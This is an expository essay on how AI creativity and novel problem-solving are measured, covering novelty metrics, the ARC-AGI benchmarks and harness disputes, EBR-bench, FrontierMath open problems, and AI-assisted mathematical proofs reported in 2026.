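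*Rarity in a reference set.* In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure a text's novelty as the share of its short, overlapping word sequences that never occur in the Pile, a huge public collection of writing. For example, "a brick can hold a door open" contains four sequences of four words, starting with "a brick can hold". If only one is absent from the Pile, the sentence's novelty is 0.25. The same words shuffled into "door brick a open hold can a" would probably score 1, although the result is meaningless. A new idea expressed in ordinary wording would score low.

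Originality scores also depend on which collection of ideas researchers use for comparison. An idea that is rare in general writing may be routine for engineers. If researchers compare models only with people, an answer that every model gives can still score high for originality because few people thought of it.

A language model can be used to judge which of two answers is more novel. On 30 MacGyver solutions, the judge that Tan and colleagues used had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the majority view of human raters. A judging model can ignore shuffled words and recognise an old idea in new wording, but it can also mistake a vivid description for an original plan or approve something physically impossible. Relying on one is risky, as the AI judge of freelance projects accepted two to three times as much work as people did.

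| Method | A useless answer that can score high | A good answer that can score low |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | An irrelevant suggestion | A small change to a common plan that makes it work |
| Semantic entropy | Ten contradictory guesses | One excellent idea that the model always gives |
| Rarity in a reference set | Shuffled words | A new idea in ordinary words |
| Judging model | An impossible plan, well described | A plan whose advantage the judge does not understand |

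### Combining novelty with usefulness

Researchers generally define creativity as novelty together with usefulness, so a novelty score alone is an incomplete measure. They disagree about how to combine the two. Wang and colleagues multiply them, while Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, average them and report feasibility separately.

Suppose novelty and usefulness are each scored from 0 to 1. A bizarre and useless answer scores 1 for novelty and 0 for usefulness, while a fairly new and fairly useful one scores 0.5 on both. Averaging the two scores gives both answers 0.5. Multiplying them is clearly better because it gives the useless answer 0 and the other 0.25, but it works only if the usefulness score is accurate.

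How a test combines novelty and quality affects real comparisons. A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable words, and people often raise it to get more creative answers. When Wang and colleagues doubled it, average novelty rose from 0.447 to 0.610, but average quality fell from 0.506 to 0.222. The product of the two averages fell by 40%, from 0.226 to 0.135, while their mean fell by only 13%. A test of novelty alone would have shown a 36% improvement.

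The researchers found the same pattern when they tried ten methods meant to make models more creative, including giving the model a persona and training it further for creativity. Eight of the methods increased novelty, and all eight reduced quality. The experiment used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow complicated instructions better.

### Models' ideas are growing more alike

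A model can give an impressive answer that is almost the same as every other model's. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for this similarity in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects, and nearly all also answered 100 open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance between answers from different companies' models.

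On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some companies have many more models than others, so the team repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance declined on both sets in every repetition.

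Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but the result does not show that, because models may instead have become better at finding the same good ideas. The program also compared each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so lists that had become more similar in layout or length could seem more similar in content. The researchers list length and structure among the things that still need checking.

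Similarity between ideas is a problem even if each idea is good. In an earlier experiment, writers with access to AI ideas produced stories that readers considered more creative, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without AI. A good suggestion helps a single writer, but not a publisher who receives a hundred stories based on it. A company that wants to try several approaches to a problem may get less variety than it expects from asking several models.

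### What creativity scores predict

The obvious way to validate a creativity test in people is to check whether high scorers go on to create more. Torrance therefore followed some of the tested schoolchildren into adulthood, but psychologists still argue about how to interpret such follow-ups. High scorers may also be more intelligent, better educated or more inclined to describe themselves as creative. In that case, a correlation between test scores and later achievement would help predict achievement but would not show that the test measured creativity.

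A test that works well for people may not work for models. A child who thinks of many uses for a brick may be curious and persistent, qualities that could help in later life. A model may list the same uses because they were in its training data. Guilford's task has been in print for decades, along with many sample answers.

The Divergent Association Task shows the problem more clearly. Test-takers list words that are as unrelated as possible, and their score depends on the distances between the words. A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well, but its score wouldn't be evidence that it could invent anything. Patel and colleagues review studies with conflicting results. One found that models beat people, while a larger one, with 9,198 people, found people slightly ahead on average. Another found that models beat the average person but not the most creative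 people, and that "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. None of these comparisons shows whether a model can find a new way to solve a problem.

The next difficulty is to separate creativity from general ability. Capable models do better at almost everything, so a creativity score may predict good results only because it is another measure of the general factor. Let *k* be the creativity score, *g* a measure of general ability, and *y* an outside criterion, such as the number of unusual solutions that worked in practice. The correlation between *k* and *y* that remains after allowing for *g* is

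$$r_{ky \cdot g} = \frac{r_{ky} - r_{kg}\,r_{gy}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{kg}^2)(1-r_{gy}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the creativity score correlates at 0.60 with practical success, and general ability correlates at 0.80 with the creativity score and at 0.75 with success. The partial correlation between the creativity score and success, controlling for general ability, is then zero, because its numerator is 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0. The creativity test adds nothing to what a general benchmark would have predicted.

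Wang and colleagues compared test scores with an outside ranking based on users' votes for models' creative writing. They divided a creative-writing benchmark into fifths by how unusual the prompts and answers were. Scores on the two most unusual fifths agreed better with the ranking (0.39 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement) than scores on the other three (0.06 to 0.15). With at most 26 models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, though dividing the benchmark into ten parts showed a statistically significant trend.

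They found much the same on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A science test is unlikely to measure creative writing, so unusual questions may simply be better at revealing general ability. The researchers accept that their method does not isolate creativity, partly because models' creative writing rankings closely follow their overall rankings.

The other tests do not settle whether they measure creativity rather than general ability. On the quiz questions, extra reasoning helped enormously, and the strongest model's score fell least between factual and creative questions, as expected if the questions measure general ability. CreativityBench ranked models in an unexpected order, but this could be because it accepts only one answer per problem. Semantic entropy did not rise consistently with a model's size or release date, so it apparently measures something other than general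 ability, though random answers would also show no consistent rise.

Luchins's design controls for general ability more directly, because it can compare a model with itself. A researcher would give a model new jar problems, some after practice on the long formula and some without. General ability affects both results, so the difference between them mostly reflects how much practice makes the model keep using the long formula. The problems must be easy enough that every model tested can find the short solution without practice, since a model that can't would appear free of the habit. Even a model that scores low for rigidity may be unable to think of a good method when it has none to start from.

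## Games with undisclosed rules

Luchins measured the force of habit by first teaching people a method. To see how solvers perform without a learned method, researchers need tasks that nobody has practised. The best-known tests of this kind come from the computer scientist François Chollet.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. He considered skill at any one task weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill at almost any single task by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs start with similar knowledge and learn to play a board game equally well, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. It should also do better at an unfamiliar game when there is no time for millions of practice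 rounds.

A test of this ability needs tasks that are new to every solver and require only knowledge every solver has. It should also measure how much experience each solver uses.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out alongside the 2019 paper. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grids contain green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and the second grids show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. The tasks require no prior knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects and shapes. People take about 30 seconds on each task.

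Language models were bad at these puzzles for years. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-4o solved only 5% of them in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public tasks.

A model without general ability could still score well. ARC Prize gave an award to a model built for puzzles that had only about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, far above GPT-4o.

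ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about 300 seconds to solve one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Some of this progress probably came from practice. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colours even though the prompt didn't list them or mention ARC-AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that developers may, deliberately or not, have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A program can generate such puzzles and check the answers, so a company could produce millions. A model trained this way would have practised many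 puzzles like the hidden ones, even though it hadn't seen those exact puzzles.

### Playing without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A game proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a *frame*, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, written as text.
2. It chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do.
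3. The game returns the next frame. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reactions don't help.
4. When the model meets the winning condition, which it also has to discover, the next level begins. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explains only how to reply. A player might press a key, see a blue square move, find that grey cells block it, and eventually discover that the level ends when the square reaches a matching outline.

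The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, because a picture of a key would suggest looking for a door. They also tried to rule out luck, and generally rejected a level if random play solved it more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed the opening level to be easier. To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common.

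Of the 135 games, 25 are public and deliberately easier. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. Scores on the last 55 decide the competition. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* explains that entrants must hand over their code for these games and that ARC Prize runs it on its own servers. One entrant told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

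Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means at least two people solved each one. A typical person would not solve them all. The rule also excludes games that people find too hard, including any that AI might find easy.

### The action-efficiency score

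The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the AI's count, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An AI that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 64%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. An AI that never finishes scores zero. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves, which discourages trying every option until something works. The report's text caps a level's score at 115%, although the formula as printed would allow 132%.

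Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the game's score is

$$E = \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}.$$

An AI that matches the baseline on three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. A further cap stops quick play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

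To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, since the AI would earn less than 4% on that level anyway. But the AI also loses the chance to play every later level. An AI that was stopped on level 3 because it was slow to work out the rules, but would have played perfectly from then on, would miss levels 4 and 5, which carry 60% of the weight.

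The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. A model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%, so these models failed almost from the start. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

### Two settings and a mathematical problem

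In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI, which said the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The model writes out private reasoning before each move, but ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every action and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames. The model could discover what a key does on move 5 and no longer have the evidence by move 50.

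OpenAI changed both settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and *compaction* summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, it finished all six levels.

The low score in July was therefore a poor estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with a working memory. It also gave little reason to doubt the mathematics, because someone solving a mathematical problem knows what to prove and can build on earlier work. In the games, the model had to discover the goal while losing its reasoning after every move.

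OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so even with both settings on, the model evidently could not learn a simple game as well as an ordinary person, although it had solved a famous conjecture. Besides any memory problem, it may have explored badly or struggled to infer the goals.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its harness simple. A harness can contain so much human problem-solving that the score is a poor measure of the model, and giving every model the same plain interface avoids this. Before the launch, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested these on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

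OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a test without this feature measures a product nobody uses. The settings also contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted much of this argument in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use. Chollet accepted that different companies' settings might make comparisons less equal, provided ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

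The comparison in that headline was also unsound because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the easier public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from hidden ones.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the 55 hidden games. The *Standard* harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* adds the two features OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

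| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, where the model had to rebuild much of its understanding on each move, but it hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter.

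The harness explains only part of Astra's higher score, contrary to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of harness in July and scored just 38.3% on easier games. Without it, Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both sets of scores from ARC Prize's results published on 4 December. The table below adds Claude Fable 5.2's higher score from ARC Prize's own list. The list doesn't name the harness, but it was presumably the Provider Adapter.

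| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A buyer should probably look at the Provider Adapter scores, because they come closer to how people use the models. But those scores no longer separate the leaders, and the benchmark has become saturated less than a year after its release. The Standard scores do separate them, but partly by how well each model performs without features it normally has, so a shared harness can still handicap one model more than another.

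The December results also covered the competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the final ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24% the previous year. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked system, which tries short sequences of actions to test ideas about a game's rules. It records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

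### Efficiency in moves and in money

Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to win. Astra wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were and which moves should follow. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened.

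This is strong evidence that Astra learned the games from little experience *within each game*. Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, which the action count doesn't measure. People arrive with a lifetime of experience, but a company can train a model on thousands of games designed to resemble the test. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Its hidden games differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out.

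The count also leaves out thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses, so people were still much more cost-efficient.

### Secret puzzles

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes 100 positions from an undisclosed variant of a well-known game. The model has to find the best next move in each position. To create the puzzles, a program plays random games up to the middle and keeps positions where one move is better than all the others. The grader compares the model's answer with that move.

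An odd-looking move gets full credit if it is the best one. The test's secrecy makes it hard for developers to prepare, but also hard for outsiders to check the test. Epoch AI does not publish the prompt or any positions, so outsiders can't see whether the model receives the rules. A model might also recognise the game and use what it knows about the ordinary version. The puzzles are therefore better evidence of skill in an unfamiliar variant than of the ability to discover rules. With only 100 puzzles, small gaps between models mean little.

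### Learning over repeated play

A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns a game within minutes. EBR-bench, also from Epoch AI, tests whether a model improves over many hours at *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. The model gets the rulebook but has to discover most of the strategy, including which 21 objectives earn points. It plays the opening part of the game ten times and can take notes. Its score is the better of its last two attempts.

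The early results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts. One reason was that the models managed "fatigue" badly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and a random player 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the available decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score.

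Newer models did score higher than older ones, but they were better from their first attempt. A final score mixes what a model could already do with what it learned, so Epoch AI later began to measure the learning separately:

$$L = \text{score with eight practice games} - \text{score with none}.$$

Both scores are the better of two attempts by the same model, so a model gets no credit for starting strong. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on average than the median person in a group of 13 and occasionally matched the best of them.

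The harness affects scores here too. Changing how soon the software summarised old material raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, praised the game but thought the memory arrangements held models back. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes, and suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a test of how models learn unaided, but the scores may understate how well models could learn with better tools.

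### A banned card

ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests how quickly players learn, rather than whether they can find unconventional solutions. A player who works out the rules in an ordinary way and follows the obvious plan can get full marks. The grader accepts any winning sequence of moves, so it won't reject a solution for being unexpected, as can happen with the single-answer object puzzles. But it gives almost no extra credit for ingenuity. If people need 20 actions, an AI that wins in two gets the same mark as one that wins in 17, because both would score above the cap.

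The technical report calls such a two-action win an exploit that should not distort the average. The win might equally be a brilliant solution within the rules, and the action count doesn't show which it is. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

EBR-bench produced a clearer case of unconventional problem-solving. Astra's scores rose sharply when it found a way to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential. The best human player had used the same approach, and Epoch AI calls it legitimate. But in September Epoch AI banned the card from the default test so that scores would reflect learning across the whole game and not "one weird trick".

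The ban makes sense for that purpose. But for anyone studying unconventional solutions, the trick may be the benchmark's most interesting result, because it worked within the rules and no earlier model had found it. Epoch AI plans to keep running a version with the card allowed, but that version won't appear on its leaderboard.

### From games to work

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that scores on its earlier tests were an early sign of useful progress. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped when reasoning models arrived, and coding agents built on such models later became successful products. But this is only one example, and scores on many other benchmarks rose over the same period.

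Even among the ARC tests, scores on one don't reliably predict scores on another. In ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. But on ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%. Different harnesses could explain some of that gap, but a buyer who saw only the scores on the first two tests, which use grid puzzles, would not have expected it.

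For a rough comparison with office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test built around projects that last several weeks. On the usual Elo scale, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. That improvement is real but much smaller than the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% or 99.9% on the games. Astra's work was also less well presented than Sol's.

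Scores on the games are even less closely connected to performance on freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both score above 97% on the games with their higher-scoring set-ups, yet evaluators accepted about twice as many of Fable's freelance projects as of Astra's. Fable also leads in the Standard harness, by 81.2% to 62.7%, which matches the order of the freelance results. With only two models, there was an even chance of the orders matching by luck.

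## Unsolved problems and discoveries withheld from the model

An unsolved problem protects better against memorised answers than a hidden game like those in ARC-AGI-3, because nobody has written the answer down. Researchers can get similar protection by asking a model for a discovery that is too recent to be in its training data. In 2026, AI solved several famous problems in mathematics and computer science, but it did poorly when researchers asked it to match recent discoveries about AI.

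### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

When nobody knows the answer to a problem, a tester has nothing to compare a model's answer with. Some answers can be checked anyway. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) do. Until August 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill in such a grid, far too many to search. But a program can check a proposed grid *H* almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, which amounts to testing whether

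$$HH^{\mathsf{T}} = 668\,I,$$

where *I* is the grid with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems like this, each with a program, or *verifier*, that checks solutions. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) judges how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers. In the lowest, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have tried and failed to solve it. A solution in the highest tier, "Breakthrough", could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Greg Burnham said on an Epoch AI podcast that the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems, and that AI doesn't help much with that.

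Epoch AI gives each model four attempts at a problem, with web search, programming tools and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. The verifier checks only the answer, so an unconventional solution can get full credit.

The need for a verifier excludes a lot of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns a function that extends the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

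to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. One zero anywhere else would disprove it, and a program could check that zero. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros. Romik therefore notes, in the editors' commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, that a disproof would suit the benchmark and a proof would not.

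For the same reason, some of the problems may have no solution that a verifier could accept, because the object they ask for may not exist. Epoch AI guesses that this affects 10% to 40% of the problems, or 5 to 20 of the 50. A perfect mathematician might therefore solve only 30, and Litt remarks that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

### The record of FrontierMath: Open Problems

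Epoch AI released a pilot version in early 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems at the end of July. It publishes no percentage scores, because it retires each problem once somebody solves it. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how much judgement the results still require:

| Problem | What happened | Epoch AI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | AI solved it during the pilot | Removed it in July as not notable enough |
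| Inverse Galois problem for the group M<sub>23</sub> | People working with AI solved it | Credited the people in August |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Three people and Claude solved it | Provisionally credited AI in August |
| A surface with many singularities | The verifier could miss correct solutions | Removed it in July |
| Stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | Any counterexample might be too large to check | Removed it |

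The hypergraph problem was the first on the benchmark that AI solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* explains that it came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it and failed. Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. A conjecture from 2019 does not meet the ten-year rule, so Epoch AI had grounds for removing it. But a benchmark that drops problems as unimportant after AI has solved them will understate what AI has done. Deciding each problem's importance in advance is meant to prevent this.

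The problem about surfaces shows that verifiers can also reject valid work. Epoch AI had noticed in June that the verifier could not handle one method of building such a surface. Epoch AI first changed the prompt, then gave up on the problem.

Deciding whether a person or an AI deserves credit for a solution is harder than deciding whether the solution is correct. One of the people who solved the M<sub>23</sub> problem said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human reasoning and the AI's. Epoch AI counted this as a human solution, because at the time it credited AI only when the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone. It relabelled several problems and suggests counting them as AI solutions when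 a comparison has only human and AI categories, so the number of AI solutions can rise without any new mathematics.

Epoch AI wanted the benchmark to provide a "denominator" for AI's contributions, a fixed list of problems against which to count the successes. The list does this for problems, but less well for attempts. Since June the website has not displayed failed ones, and other people can try the problems as often as they like. OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, so it can check its own attempts automatically. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

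$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which is 8% for Epoch AI's four attempts and 98% for 200. A solution from a company and a failure in Epoch AI's own test can come from the same model.

A companion benchmark is better for ranking models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so answers need not be a single object. According to the announcement, every model works in the same published harness, with the same budget and no human guidance.

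A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Bloom keeps the main public list of Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years before the list was updated. A model that "solves" such a problem may have read the solution.

### Three results from November 2026

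The most important AI results in mathematics came from outside these benchmarks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within a week. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By this account, the early strategy was at least partly human, and Claude did most of the work of finishing the proof.

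The second result concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a set of places and the cost of each possible link between them, the task is to connect all the places as cheaply as possible. If the links between three towns cost 1, 2 and 3, the answer is to build the first two. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that uses no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, *m*. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe how close they had come:

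- Karger, Klein and Tarjan had an algorithm that ran in proportion to *m*, but it relied on random choices.
- Chazelle's algorithm avoided random choices, and took time proportional to *m* × *α*(*m*, *n*), where *n* is the number of places. The function *α* grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist.
- Pettie and Ramachandran found an algorithm in 2002 that was provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, among those that only compare costs. They could not work out how fast that was.

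*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) closed the gap on 23 November. If the new algorithm also only compares costs, Pettie and Ramachandran's runs in time proportional to *m* as well, so computer scientists had a solution for more than 20 years but couldn't prove it was one. The practical gain is therefore small, but the question had been open for decades. In a statement that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

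Aaronson had a personal interest in the third result, which Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered formulas that take *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the formula is a polynomial of degree *d* and its value varies by a reasonable amount, then at least one input must have an influence of

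$$\frac{1}{\text{poly}(d)}$$

or more, where influence measures how much the value changes when that input flips. The bound does not depend on *n*, so the influence cannot be spread too thinly over a million inputs. If it could, quantum computers might have had a large advantage on a certain class of problems. Aaronson had expected the conjecture to be true, but an attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

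### From one solution to general ability

Each of these results shows that AI, with the help it had, can solve that problem, even if it scores low on benchmarks. A proof is also harder to fake than a test score, because thousands of people have a reason to look for mistakes in it.

A solved problem is weak evidence of how often the same system would succeed on other problems. Suppose one company tries its model on 2,000 open problems and solves 20, while another tries 50 and solves 5. The first company can announce four times as many discoveries, but its success rate is 1%, compared with 10% for the second. Companies rarely publish the number of problems they tried, so readers cannot rank their models by the discoveries they announce.

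The amount of human help also varies from case to case. A professional mathematician directed the early work on the Riemann hypothesis, and someone without that training might have made no progress with the same model. Giving an older model the same guidance would be one way to measure the newer model's contribution. If the older model fails where the newer one succeeded, the improvement in the model was essential, though the guidance may have been too.

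### The dispute over "new ideas"

A problem can stay unsolved for decades because it needs an unconventional solution, but also because it needs a very long calculation or few people have tried it. In commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom says it would be "a little disappointing" if AI solved some of the benchmark's problems through clever brute force and obscure ideas from the literature. Litt warns that when AI breaks a record, only examining the method afterward can show whether it did something new or just used more computing power.

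In mid-2026, experts associated with the benchmark broadly agreed that AI had not yet produced fundamentally new techniques. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive results had applied known techniques. In August, Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, reported a sense that mathematicians saw AI's insights as the sort that people regularly have.

Those opinions predate the November results, and such judgements can become outdated quickly. In the summer, Romik correctly predicted that AI would produce at least one dramatic new theorem within a year. Romik also expected any breakthrough proofs in that year to be fairly short and to consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither short nor a counterexample.

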